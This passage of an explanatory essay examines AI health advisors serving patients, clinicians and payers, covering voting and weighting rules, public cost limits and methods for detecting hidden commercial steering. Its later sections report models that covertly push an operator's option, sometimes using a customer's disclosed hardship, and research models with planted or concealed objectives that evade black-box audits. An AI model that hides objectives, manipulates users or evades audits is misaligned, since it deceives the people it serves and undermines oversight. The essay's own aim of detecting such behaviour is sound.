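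In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a shop that tells the model not to bring up competitors' products. When a customer asks for one, the approved reply is to decline and offer to describe the shop's similar products. OpenAI gave operators this freedom because it expected those that restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. That expectation is reasonable for a recipe app but much less so for a health plan, because Americans with employer coverage can usually choose a plan only once a year, and only from those their employer offers.

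That earlier version also barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model developers, but not for an operator. The model was objective by default, but an operator could change that without the user knowing, although OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit some kinds of deliberate deception. OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it will never use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover an insurer's app built on the same model. The October update keeps objectivity as a default, and most of the rules are still defaults that operators and users can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

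As written, then, Anthropic's rules protect a patient from an operator somewhat better than OpenAI's do. But neither company claims that its models always follow its rules, and in the airline experiment Claude 4.5 Opus almost never told customers about the sponsorship.

Both sets of rules settle less when the patient is not the user. Askell and colleagues assign roles by a person's place in the conversation. A patient who types her symptoms into her insurer's app is a user, with all the protections above. If the insurer's nurse types them in instead, the patient is what the constitution calls a non-principal. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards her and avoid causing her significant harm, but it doesn't have to represent her interests. The constitution compares such a person to the other side in a negotiation.

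This may be good enough for a clinician's reference tool, since the clinician has duties to the patient. In a payer's review tool, though, the operator and the user both work for the payer. Claude should not lie about the patient's case, but nothing clearly requires it to look for the missing record that would get her drug approved. Under OpenAI's updated Spec, the model should consider the circumstances of the people its work affects, according to Newsroom America. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains how to weigh a patient's loss against a payer's saving.

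### One choice under several rules

Suppose a patient, her clinician and her payer each score three options from 0 to 10: a brand-name drug, a cheaper drug that is medically equivalent, and trying an older drug first. The patient and the clinician are used to the brand and slightly prefer it to the cheaper drug.

| Option | Patient | Clinician | Payer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand drug | 9 | 7 | 1 | 17 |
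| Equivalent cheaper drug | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| Older drug first | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 |

An advisor could recommend any of the three, depending on how it combines the scores.

| Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Add up the scores | Cheaper drug |
| Add them up, counting the payer three times | Older drug first, with 37 against 35 and 19 |
| Let each party vote for its favourite | Brand drug, by two votes to one |
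| Follow the patient's favourite | Brand drug |
| Keep the options within one point of the patient's favourite, then take the least costly | Cheaper drug |
| Choose the option whose lowest score is highest | Cheaper drug |

If the payer's scores have a weight of *w* and the others a weight of 1, the totals are 16 + *w* for the brand, 14 + 7*w* for the cheaper drug and 7 + 10*w* for the older one. The cheaper drug wins whenever *w* is between 1/3 and 7/3. This makes the compromise fairly robust, but if the payer counts for a little more than twice as much as each of the others, its first choice, the older drug, wins. An operator could change the model's answers in the same way without choosing a number, by adding a line to the system prompt such as "give strong consideration to plan costs", and nobody would know what weight that line had set.

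Voting gives mild and strong preferences equal weight. The clinician prefers the brand-name drug to the cheaper one by one point and the payer prefers the cheaper one by six, yet their votes cancel out. The result also depends on who votes. The clinician is arguably there to inform the patient's decision and has little stake of her own, but without her the vote is tied.

### Adding up preferences

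The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that adding up scores is less arbitrary than it looks. His theorem assumes that each party's preferences, and the overall preferences an advisor would act on, obey the standard rules for rational choice under risk. Each party then has a utility for every outcome. The theorem also assumes that when every party is indifferent between two options, the overall ranking is indifferent too. It follows that the overall value of an option *x* must, apart from a constant, be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities:

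*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + *a*₃*u*₃(*x*)

The theorem gives the form of the rule but not the weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. In practice, a party's weight is also hard to separate from the scale it uses to score the options. If the payer in the example scored its options from 0 to 30 while the others used 0 to 10, the plain sum would favour the older drug, just as it would if the payer's weight were tripled.

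Doctors and economists have ways to put patients on a common scale. In one method that Yu and colleagues describe, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living for some years in poor health and a gamble that offers either the same number of years in normal health, with probability *p*, or death. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference. If that happens at 0.9, her condition has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from death at 0 to normal health at 1. Treating two people who both answer 0.9 as equally badly off is an assumption, though a workable one. An insurance company can't take part in the gamble because it has no health of its own. To put its budget on the same scale, someone has to estimate how much health other patients would gain from the money.

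Another objection, from the economist Peter Diamond, is that a weighted sum can ignore fairness. If two equally ill patients need the only dose of a drug, the formula gives the same value to tossing a coin as to giving the dose to whichever patient the doctor likes better. Most people would think the coin toss is fairer. A payer that divides money among its members has to consider this kind of fairness, which no set of weights can represent.

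### Why voting doesn't solve the problem

An advisor could avoid comparing scales by using only each party's ranking of the options, but then the majority's preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose the patient still ranks the brand first, the cheaper drug second and the older drug last. The clinician now ranks the cheaper drug first and the brand last, because she expects the brand's high copay to make the patient stop taking it. The payer ranks the older drug first but puts the brand ahead of the cheaper drug, because the brand's manufacturer pays a rebate.

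In a majority vote, the patient and the payer choose the brand over the cheaper drug, the patient and the clinician choose the cheaper drug over the older one, and the clinician and the payer choose the older drug over the brand. Every option loses to one of the others, so if the advisor compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. An operator could therefore choose the result by setting the order of the comparisons, and still truthfully claim that the majority had decided each one.

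In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer way of combining rankings can't fix this. When there are at least three options, no method of turning the parties' rankings into one consistent overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever the parties' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the parties rank those two.
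- No single party's preferences always prevail.

Strict patient priority meets the first three conditions but breaks the fourth. In politics, that would make the patient a dictator. It is much less objectionable when the decision is about what goes into her own body, but the objection applies again when other people pay for her choice.

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. Adding up scores avoids its limits, but only if the scores are comparable between principals. Yu and colleagues see similar limits even in groups of only patients. In the nominal group technique, patients write down their preferences separately, discuss them and then vote. This reduces the pressure to agree with the group, but the result may not match what any particular patient wants.

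### Why the parties might exaggerate

All these rules depend on what each party says it wants, and a party may gain by misreporting it. In the scored example, suppose the payer reports 0, 0 and 10 for the three options when its true scores are 1, 7 and 10. The sums become 16, 14 and 17, so the payer gets the older drug it wanted. If the patient also exaggerated, reporting 10, 0 and 0, the brand would win, and the payer could not prevent this with any scores on the 10-point scale as long as the clinician was honest. In practice, a payer might write stricter coverage criteria than it needed, and a patient might tell a chatbot that she could not possibly tolerate the older drug.

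*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to AI systems that serve several people. The theorem shows that when at least three outcomes are possible, any rule that doesn't make one party a dictator will sometimes reward a party for misreporting its preferences. The paper mentions payment schemes that can make honesty worthwhile, such as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each party for the loss its report causes the others.

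If each point in the example were worth $100, an honest payer would get the cheaper drug, worth $700 to it. Without the payer, the patient and the clinician would have chosen the brand, worth $1,600 to them combined. The cheaper drug is worth $1,400 to them, so the payer owes the $200 difference and comes out $500 ahead. By exaggerating, the payer could get the older drug, worth $1,000 to it. But that drug is worth only $700 to the others, so the payer would owe $900 and come out just $100 ahead. The payer therefore does better by being honest. However, the same scheme would charge the patient $100 for wanting a better drug than the others would have chosen for her, and a richer patient could bid more for the same relief.

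In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) try to encourage honesty without such charges. People first do some work that benefits themselves. A robot infers what each of them wants from the work they choose, then acts to maximize the group's total benefit. Someone could mislead the robot by choosing the wrong work, but would lose some of the benefit of their own work. If people get a large enough share of their total benefit from their own work, honesty is the best strategy for each of them, whatever the others do.

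Medicine often does not meet that condition. A seriously ill patient gets most of her benefit from the treatment and little from anything she could do for herself beforehand. Her behaviour can also mislead the advisor unintentionally. An advisor that inferred her preferences from missed appointments might conclude that she cared little about her health, when she could not get time off work.

So far the parties have influenced the advisor only by reporting their preferences, but some can also offer its operator money. In *Common Agency* (1986), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston modelled several principals who each promise the same agent a payment that depends on what it does. The agent responds to the combined offers, and under some conditions this competition leads to the action that is best for the group as a whole.

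However, a party that makes no offer has no influence. Suppose an operator's advisor can recommend a brand-name drug, which is worth $200 to the drugmaker, or a cheaper drug, which is worth $150 to the plan and $70 to the patient. The cheaper drug is worth $20 more in total, but the patient isn't bidding, so the drugmaker can win by offering slightly more than $150. If a federal programme paid for the drug, this offer could be an illegal kickback. This bidding model describes the operator's incentives better than the software's behaviour, because in the airline experiment the commission had no consistent effect on what the AI models recommended.

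### Giving each party its own advisor

The patient, the clinician and the payer could each have their own advisor, so that no single system has to combine their preferences. A patient would know that her advisor worked for her, and it could look for mistakes in the payer's reasoning. Anthropic's constitution already allows for this arrangement. One copy of Claude may negotiate with another copy that represents a different person, and each should be honest with the other side without representing its interests.

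The result would depend heavily on what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. In the scored example, suppose the patient would then have to try the older drug first unless an outside reviewer ordered the plan to cover the brand. If the chance of such an order is *q*, a review gives the patient an expected score of 3 + 6*q* and the payer 10 − 9*q*. Agreeing on the cheaper drug would give the patient 8 and the payer 7. Leaving aside the cost and delay of a review, the payer would rather settle if *q* is above 1/3, and the patient would if *q* is below 5/6. If *q* were 50 percent, both would settle. If it were 10 percent, the payer would have no reason to compromise, however well the patient's advisor argued.

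Even if each party has its own advisor, they still need an independent judge, and patients need a realistic way to reach one. Few patients now appeal refusals, so an advisor that prepared appeals automatically could lead payers to make better offers. It could also start a costly contest in which one system writes appeals and another rejects them, both sending more and more documents to the same human reviewers.

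A wealthy insurer could also afford a better advisor than most of its members could, and some patients would have none. If both sides' advisors used the same developer's model, they might share biases, such as a tendency to recommend brand-name drugs, and neither would challenge the other about them.

### Sharing the facts and separating the values

An advisor could instead give everyone the same factual account and then show each party's priorities separately. This follows decision analysis, which separates how likely each outcome is from how much people value it. For the 14-year-old in the growth-hormone case, the account would give the chances of various height gains, the number of injections, the side effects and the cost to each party. The boy, his parents, the endocrinologist and the insurer could then each explain what they would choose and why.

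The system could write the factual part of its advice before it knew who was asking, so that no one's role affected the facts. When the researchers had GPT-4 argue for the doctor and then for the insurer, it gave each side its own scientific justification. Under this proposal, both sides would have to argue from the same estimates, and a reader could see whether they disagreed about the evidence or about what the treatment was worth.

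Settling the facts first also has a theoretical justification. Harsanyi's result depends on the parties agreeing about probabilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that when people differ in both beliefs and values, a group generally can't combine the beliefs separately from the values and still respect every unanimous preference. Some unanimous preferences may not deserve respect. A patient might agree to try an older drug because she thinks it will probably work, while her insurer agrees because it expects her to give up when the drug fails. Their agreement depends on at least one of them being wrong about the drug.

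However, a factual account can't be entirely free of values. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a standard equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black. Researchers had added the adjustment to make the estimate more accurate, but hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new version without race, meant to balance accuracy and fairness. Even this simple equation required someone to decide which errors mattered most. An advisor that summarized a drug trial would have to make similar choices, such as whether to mention tiredness as well as survival.

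This approach also doesn't make the decision. It would help people who disagree because they have misunderstood the evidence, but if the boy and the insurer accept the same facts and still disagree, someone else has to decide whether the plan will pay.

### Limits set in public

England makes many such decisions before a patient asks. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for a new drug. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a health state with a utility of 0.7 counts as 0.7. To compare a drug with existing treatment, NICE divides the drug's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides and checks the result against a threshold.

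For many years NICE's usual threshold was between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, in an agreement with the United States on drug prices, the UK government committed to raising it to between £25,000 and £35,000 from April 2026. NICE normally considers a drug below the lower figure good value. For a drug between the two figures, its committee also considers factors such as the certainty of the evidence. NICE gives extra weight to benefits for people with severe diseases, publishes its reasoning and allows appeals.

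Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a test for limits of this kind in 1997, when they were writing about American insurers. Even people who disagree about how to share limited money, they argued, can accept a decision as fair if it meets four conditions:

- The payer publishes the decision and its reasons.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting members' needs with limited money.
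- Patients and doctors can challenge the decision, and the payer can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Someone makes sure that the payer meets the other three conditions.

A cost limit hidden in a system prompt fails the first condition. It also makes the others hard to meet, because patients can't challenge a rule they don't know exists. If the payer publishes the limit, an AI advisor can tell the patient that her plan won't cover a drug, explain the published reason and help her look for an exception.

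Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a good decision. Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS was producing an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent. If so, when NICE approves a drug at £30,000 per QALY, other patients lose more health than the drug's recipients gain, and the higher threshold makes this worse. Drug companies reply that a low threshold delays new medicines and discourages investment in Britain. The government raised the threshold as part of an international deal on drug prices, and it is debatable whether this kind of reason would meet Daniels and Sabin's second condition.

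The United States has no equivalent of NICE, and federal law bars Medicare from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers. Disability groups have long objected that QALYs count an extra year of life as worth less when the person has a disability. American insurers can still publish their own limits and reasons, but a commercial insurer's members can't be sure that the money it saves will go to other patients.

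### A patient who refuses treatment

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat that puts her at risk of a stroke. Her doctor recommends a blood thinner, but she refuses it because her sister had a serious bleed on one. Her insurer favours the drug because a stroke would cost far more. The woman scores treatment at 3 and no treatment at 8, the doctor scores them at 9 and 2, and the insurer scores them at 7 and 4.

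Treatment wins by 19 to 14 when the scores are added, and by two to one when the parties vote. Both results are unacceptable, because an adult who understands her situation has a legal and moral right to refuse a drug, however many other people would prefer her to take it. Only a veto reliably protects that right. If the woman's scores counted double, the two options would tie at 22, and a slightly more worried doctor would overrule her.

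Patient priority gets this case right, but the version with a one-point tolerance could choose a drug the patient had refused. If she scored no treatment at 6 and treatment at 5, the rule would keep both options and choose the cheaper one, which could be the drug. The rule is safe only if the advisor first removes every option the patient doesn't consent to.

A patient can turn down a blood thinner on her own, but that right doesn't let her require the doctor to prescribe something harmful or the insurer to pay for it. A single score for each option hides this difference between refusing a treatment and demanding one.

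An advisor can still help her reconsider. If her yearly risk of a stroke were 4 percent and the drug would cut it to 1.5 percent while raising her risk of serious bleeding from 1 to 2 percent, she might change her mind after seeing the figures side by side, or she might decide that a bleed like her sister's frightens her more than a stroke does. Under the updated Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the model may raise facts and consequences that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

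A weakness of separate advisors here is that the doctor's or insurer's advisor could keep pressing the patient with new arguments without getting tired. Public limits don't help either, since NICE can decide what the NHS will offer but not what a patient must accept. Giving the patient priority fails when she can't understand the decision, for instance because of advanced dementia. Someone else must then decide for her, and the advisor would need to know who has the legal authority to do so.

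### A cheaper drug that is slightly worse

Suppose an expensive drug works for 62 in 100 patients and a cheaper one for 60. The patient scores the expensive drug 9 and the cheaper one 8. Under strict patient priority, the advisor would always recommend the expensive drug, even if the difference in price could pay for several other people's treatment. The patient does nothing wrong by wanting it, but a health plan that accepted every such request would have to raise its premiums or cut other care.

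Under the one-point tolerance, the advisor would recommend the cheaper, less effective drug whether it saved £4,000 or £1. The patient's loss could also grow over time. If the plan replaced her drug every year with one that scored a point lower, and measured each change against the previous year's drug, the score could fall from 9 to 4 in five years without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the advisor would have to compare every option with the best one available.

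NICE's method takes the size of the saving into account. If the expensive drug provides an extra 0.02 QALYs per patient and costs £4,000 more, each additional QALY costs £200,000, far above the threshold. If the drug costs £400 more, each additional QALY costs £20,000, and NICE would probably recommend it. An advisor could explain this to the patient. It could also explain that two patients in every hundred would respond only to the more expensive drug, assuming that everyone who responds to the cheaper one would also respond to it.

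Those two patients lose a substantial amount, even though the average loss is only 0.02 QALYs, and usually nobody can identify them before treatment starts. A plan can make the limit fairer by covering the expensive drug for anyone for whom the cheaper one has failed, provided patients can switch quickly. The payer saves money whenever someone who qualifies doesn't ask to switch, so an advisor working for the patient would have to watch for signs of failure and tell her when she could switch.

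## How a hidden commercial objective could be detected

When a payer publishes its cost limit, anyone can check an advisor's answers against it. To detect a hidden commercial objective, an investigator has to show that the advice changes with financial incentives even when the patient's case is the same. How well she can do that depends on whether she can only question the advisor or also has access to prescribing records, the model itself or the company's files.

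### The paired test

For an auditor who can use only the chat window, the most useful method is a paired test, which compares answers to cases that are identical except for one commercial fact. The auditor might ask about a 58-year-old man with high cholesterol in many separate conversations, naming insurer A in half of them and insurer B in the rest. If both plans cover the same drugs on the same terms, the advice should be about the same.

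Besides the recommended drug, the auditor should record the order of the options, any omissions, the prices and the links. Wójcik and colleagues recommend deciding which options are clinically reasonable before scoring any answers. Where possible, the scorers should not know which company would gain. Otherwise they may notice only the omissions that fit their suspicions.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, although nobody had sponsored it. A test that swaps brand names therefore measures the effect of fame along with that of any sponsorship. An auditor would do better to keep the same brands in every conversation and make each one the sponsor in turn, so that the effect of fame cancels out.

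Almost any edit can change a model's answer slightly. In the aneurysm cases described earlier, the advice depended partly on who described the patient. The auditor therefore needs a control edit with no commercial meaning, such as a different appointment day. If that changes the answers as much as a change of sponsor does, she has found that the model is unstable but has no evidence of steering.

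### How many answers the test needs

Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the auditor needs enough answers to tell a real change from chance. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5 percent significance) and want an 80 percent chance of catching a real change of a given size (80 percent power). If a share *p*₁ of answers recommend the drug without the sponsor and *p*₂ with it, the number of independent answers needed in each arm of the test is roughly:

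*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. For a rise from 34 to 48 percent, slightly larger than the rise drug advertisements produced in the study by Omar and colleagues, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.474 / 0.0196, or about 190.

| Rise in recommendations | Answers needed in each arm |
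|---|---|
| 34% to 48% | 190 |
| 34% to 44% | 370 |
| 34% to 39% | 1,450 |
| 34% to 36% | 8,900 |

Small increases in how often an advisor recommends a sponsor's drug are hard to detect, because finding an increase one-seventh as large requires checking about 47 times as many answers. A graduate student could catch crude steering in an afternoon, but a sponsor that settled for an increase of two percentage points might go unnoticed for years. If a million patients a year asked about the drug, that increase would mean 20,000 more recommendations.

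The formula assumes independent answers, so the auditor needs many different cases. Asking 190 times about one man with high cholesterol does not provide independent evidence about patients in general. In the typical case, most of the models that Chandak and colleagues tested gave the same answer all ten times, so repeating a question can add almost no information.

If she uses the same cases in both arms, she needs fewer of them when the model answers consistently. If the model always repeated itself and the sponsor only ever moved answers towards its own drug, about 55 cases, each asked once with the sponsor and once without, would be enough to detect the rise from 34 to 48 percent. Detecting the rise to 36 percent would take about 390. Real models don't fit these assumptions exactly, so a small pilot is the best way to find out how many cases a full test needs.

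Two common complications raise the required sample size again. An auditor who checks 20 drugs at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent. A stricter threshold of 0.25 percent per drug solves this, but raises the requirement from 190 answers per arm to about 360. Auditors also tend to use another language model to score the answers. If that model is right 90 percent of the time, a true difference of 14 points looks like 11, and the auditor needs about 300 answers per arm. A larger sample would not have fixed the coding errors that Maier and colleagues found in their own software, so someone should also read a few hundred answers.

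### When an outsider can't switch the sponsor off

Researchers who write their own system prompt can add or remove a sponsor, but they are then testing a model rather than the product patients use. Only the operator can edit the product's prompt. An outsider can ask the chatbot to ignore its sponsors but cannot tell whether it did. To test the product, the outsider has to find another way to vary the sponsor while keeping the patient's details the same.

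An auditor could ask an advisor the same questions every week and compare its answers before and after the date of a sponsorship contract. A model update in the same month could also change the answers, so the auditor should also track a similar drug with no deal. If recommendations of the sponsored drug rose from 34 to 48 percent while those of the other drug rose from 30 to 36 percent, the deal could account for 8 points of the sponsored drug's 14-point increase. This comparison uses four percentages instead of two, so each must be based on about twice as many answers to match the precision of tracking the sponsored drug alone.

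Wójcik and colleagues advise recording the product version, account type, date and location with every answer. They say a difference between rival platforms is not enough evidence by itself, because the platforms also differ in their models, sources and design.

An auditor could also compare regions with different advertising rules. OpenAI generally allows no medical advertising outside the United States, so the auditor could ask the same questions from Detroit and from Windsor, just across the Canadian border. The two countries also differ in prices and approved drugs, which a good advisor should take into account, so the test works best for conditions that doctors treat the same way in both.

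The auditor could also compare the advice given to paid and free accounts, because OpenAI shows ads only on ChatGPT's cheaper plans. Subscribers to plans without ads might also get a better model, which could change the advice by itself. To allow for this, the auditor could check whether the gap between accounts is wider on topics where OpenAI permits ads than on topics where it bars them. She may well find nothing, since *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) identified no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the text of an answer.

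Members can test an insurer's assistant whenever their plan changes its preferred drug. The assistant should then change what it tells them about coverage and cost. If it also starts describing the newly preferred drug as more effective, with no new evidence, the plan's preference has probably influenced the medical advice.

When none of these comparisons is available, the auditor needs an independent standard. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, used performance benchmarks to measure how far models overrate their own developers' AI products, a tendency that was strongest in OpenAI's models. For drugs, the standard could be a clinical guideline, but guidelines often list several drugs as equally suitable, and that is where a sponsor has the most room to influence the choice.

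### Spotting steering in a single conversation

A regulator reading a complaint may have only one conversation as evidence. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough to detect a hidden commercial goal. They gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in fields that included health and insurance. They first recorded which option each model recommended without a goal, then instructed it in the system prompt to get the customer to choose the other. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 samples without a goal, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it gave her tight finances as a reason to take it.

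Fourteen of the 15 models followed instructions to push the operator's option. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed it in at most 2.1 percent of answers under any instruction. Among the nine open models, the share of answers pushing the operator's option rose from 13.9 to 54.1 percent.

Jiang and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognize answers that used something the customer had disclosed, such as anxiety or money trouble, to promote an option. The classifiers were right 79 percent of the time from the reply alone, while language models without special training averaged at most 62 percent. It was harder to detect whether an operator had instructed the assistant to promote the option. When the assistant was instructed to hide its goal, a classifier trained only on openly stated goals scored 53 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on several styles of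 instruction raised the score to 84.

These tests contained equal numbers of manipulative and ordinary answers, and real conversations almost certainly don't. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested how well language models detect ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial manipulation. When GPT-4.1 was told which kind to look for, it missed 12 percent of the true cases on average and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones. If only 100 of 10,000 real conversations were manipulative, a detector with those error rates would produce 88 correct flags and 990 false ones. When GPT-4.1 had to look for manipulation in general, both error rates rose to about 20 percent.

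A classifier this unreliable cannot prove from one transcript that an operator slanted the advice. It is still useful in a paired test, because its false alarms should occur about equally often in both arms and mostly cancel out. The auditor can then show that steering has increased without knowing which answers were slanted.

### Prescribing and referral records

Chat transcripts show what an advisor recommended, and prescribing records show whether anyone acted on the recommendation. An analyst can track the same clinicians' prescribing before and after a sponsorship deal and compare it with that of clinicians the deal did not affect, much as Carey and colleagues did to study drug-company payments.

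Suppose a company has built its advisor into the record software of 300 clinics, then signs a deal with a drugmaker in March. The table shows the sponsored drug's share of prescriptions in its class.

| | Before the deal | After the deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics with the advisor | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Clinics without it | 18% | 21% | +3 points |

Use of the drug was rising in both groups, so the estimated effect of the deal is 3 points, half the change in the first row. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed equally without the deal. The analyst can check whether they moved together in earlier months, but that does not rule out another cause in March. The drugmaker may have sent sales representatives to the same clinics, or an insurer that covers many of their patients may have changed its formulary. The analyst can partly check this by looking at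 the drugmaker's other products. If those gained just as much in the same clinics, the sales representatives are a likelier cause than the advisor.

The choice of comparison group can make an AI advisor's effect on prescribing look larger or smaller than it is. Clinics that adopt an advisor early may also be quick to adopt new drugs, which would exaggerate the effect. Doctors without the advisor may copy colleagues who have it, which would hide part of the effect. Comparing only the doctors who saw a recommendation with those who did not is even more misleading, as the Practice Fusion case showed.

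The effect would also be smaller in prescription records than in the advisor's recommendations. If a deal raised an advisor's recommendations of a drug by 14 percentage points, but doctors consulted it for only a tenth of the relevant prescriptions and followed the change a third of the time, the drug's share of prescriptions would rise by less than half a point. If the drug's share started at 20 percent, detecting that rise would take more than 100,000 prescriptions in each group, and more still because prescriptions written by the same doctor tend to be similar. One hospital's records would be too small for this, so an investigator would need a larger source, such as a national claims database.

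Steering by a payer leaves less evidence in the records because it often results in care that never happens. If an insurer introduced its assistant in some states before others, an analyst could compare how many members who were refused coverage appealed in each. A drop in appeals where the assistant was in use might be harmless, since the assistant may have explained to people with weak cases why they would lose. In that case, the remaining appeals should succeed more often. If the number of appeals fell by a third and the success rate stayed the same, members with good cases had probably given up too.

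To check referrals, the analyst would track the share of patients who go to clinics the operator owns. Wójcik and colleagues cite research linking hospitals' ownership of physician practices to changes in where patients are referred and how much is spent on them. A chatbot that starts sending patients to its new owner's clinics could produce a similar pattern. The analyst could not tell from the records whether patients went there because of the chatbot's wording or because those clinics had earlier appointments.

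### Auditing the model itself

If the operator cooperates, an auditor can delete the sponsor's instruction from the system prompt and ask the same question again, which outsiders cannot do. This test won't reveal a preference stored in the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Researchers study that problem by training a hidden objective into a model and challenging others to find it.

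The best-known experiment is by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They taught a model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They then trained it to give whatever answers it believed those systems would score highly, and to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret, helped, as did searching the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

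A contest between human teams is hard to repeat, since people who know the answer can't take part again. Later studies therefore use AI investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with such an agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work and did not flag the two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide the sabotage, which made them easier to catch.

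*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and harder set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or subtle self-promotion, and has been further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Tools that read the model's internal activity generally helped less. For models given the training that made detection hardest, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

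The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. But allowing ten guesses is generous, because a regulator who made ten different accusations against a company would not get far if only one were correct.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. An AI investigator using the add-on succeeded on 59 percent of AuditBench attempts, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool in their comparison. AuditBench's own current figure for its best tool is 58 percent, so the real advantage may be smaller. When applied to an open copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' experiment, the add-on revealed 16 of the model's 52 habits, but never the objective that connected them.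 A commercial audit with a similar result might find that an advisor praises one brand, mentions a rival's side effects and skips the generic, but not that all three habits serve the same sponsor.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested for a suspected behaviour by briefly training a model on blatant examples of it while letting only a small part of the model change. A model that already had the behaviour picked it up faster than one that did not. The difference in speed distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. The researchers have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

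Auditors checking for a hidden commercial objective have a clear advantage over the investigators in these studies because they know roughly what to look for. They can start with a short list of advertisers, owners and partners that the advisor might favour. Kane and colleagues' method requires this kind of suspicion as a starting point. Self-promotion, the planted behaviour closest to a commercial goal, was also among the easiest to find in AuditBench because it appeared in ordinary answers.

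In other ways, a commercial goal could be much harder to find. A model that recommends one of two good drugs slightly too often never gives an answer that looks strange, so an investigator needs the large samples of a paired test to detect the bias. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that the behaviours they planted through narrow extra training may be easier to detect than tendencies that develop more diffusely. A developer that rewarded sales throughout training could produce such a diffuse tendency.

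An operator can add a commercial objective outside the model, through the system prompt, the search index or the buttons below the answer. An audit of the model's weights would not detect it. Such an audit is useful to a hospital choosing a model to build on, but patients need someone to test the finished product.

### Why an audit can still mislead

Companies tend to spend on promotion when they have good news, such as a successful trial or a new approval. An advisor that starts recommending a drug more often in the month of a promotional deal may therefore be responding to better evidence. To check this, an auditor could give the same cases and the new evidence to doctors who do not know about the deal. If their choices shift as much as the advisor's, the evidence is enough to explain the change.

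A test on typical patients can also miss an objective that affects only some people. Suppose an advisor recommended a drug 74 percent of the time instead of 34 percent, but only to the 5 percent of users who had just received a diagnosis. Across all users, the rate would rise by 2 percentage points, and an auditor would need about 8,900 answers per arm to detect the change. An auditor who knew to test only newly diagnosed users would need fewer than 30 per arm.

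AuditBench includes a model of this kind, which gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The AI investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, but it did much better with a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. But Lamerton and Roger found that outside audits mostly missed loyalties that appear only under narrow conditions. Knowing the beneficiary helped a little, and checking the training data worked better.

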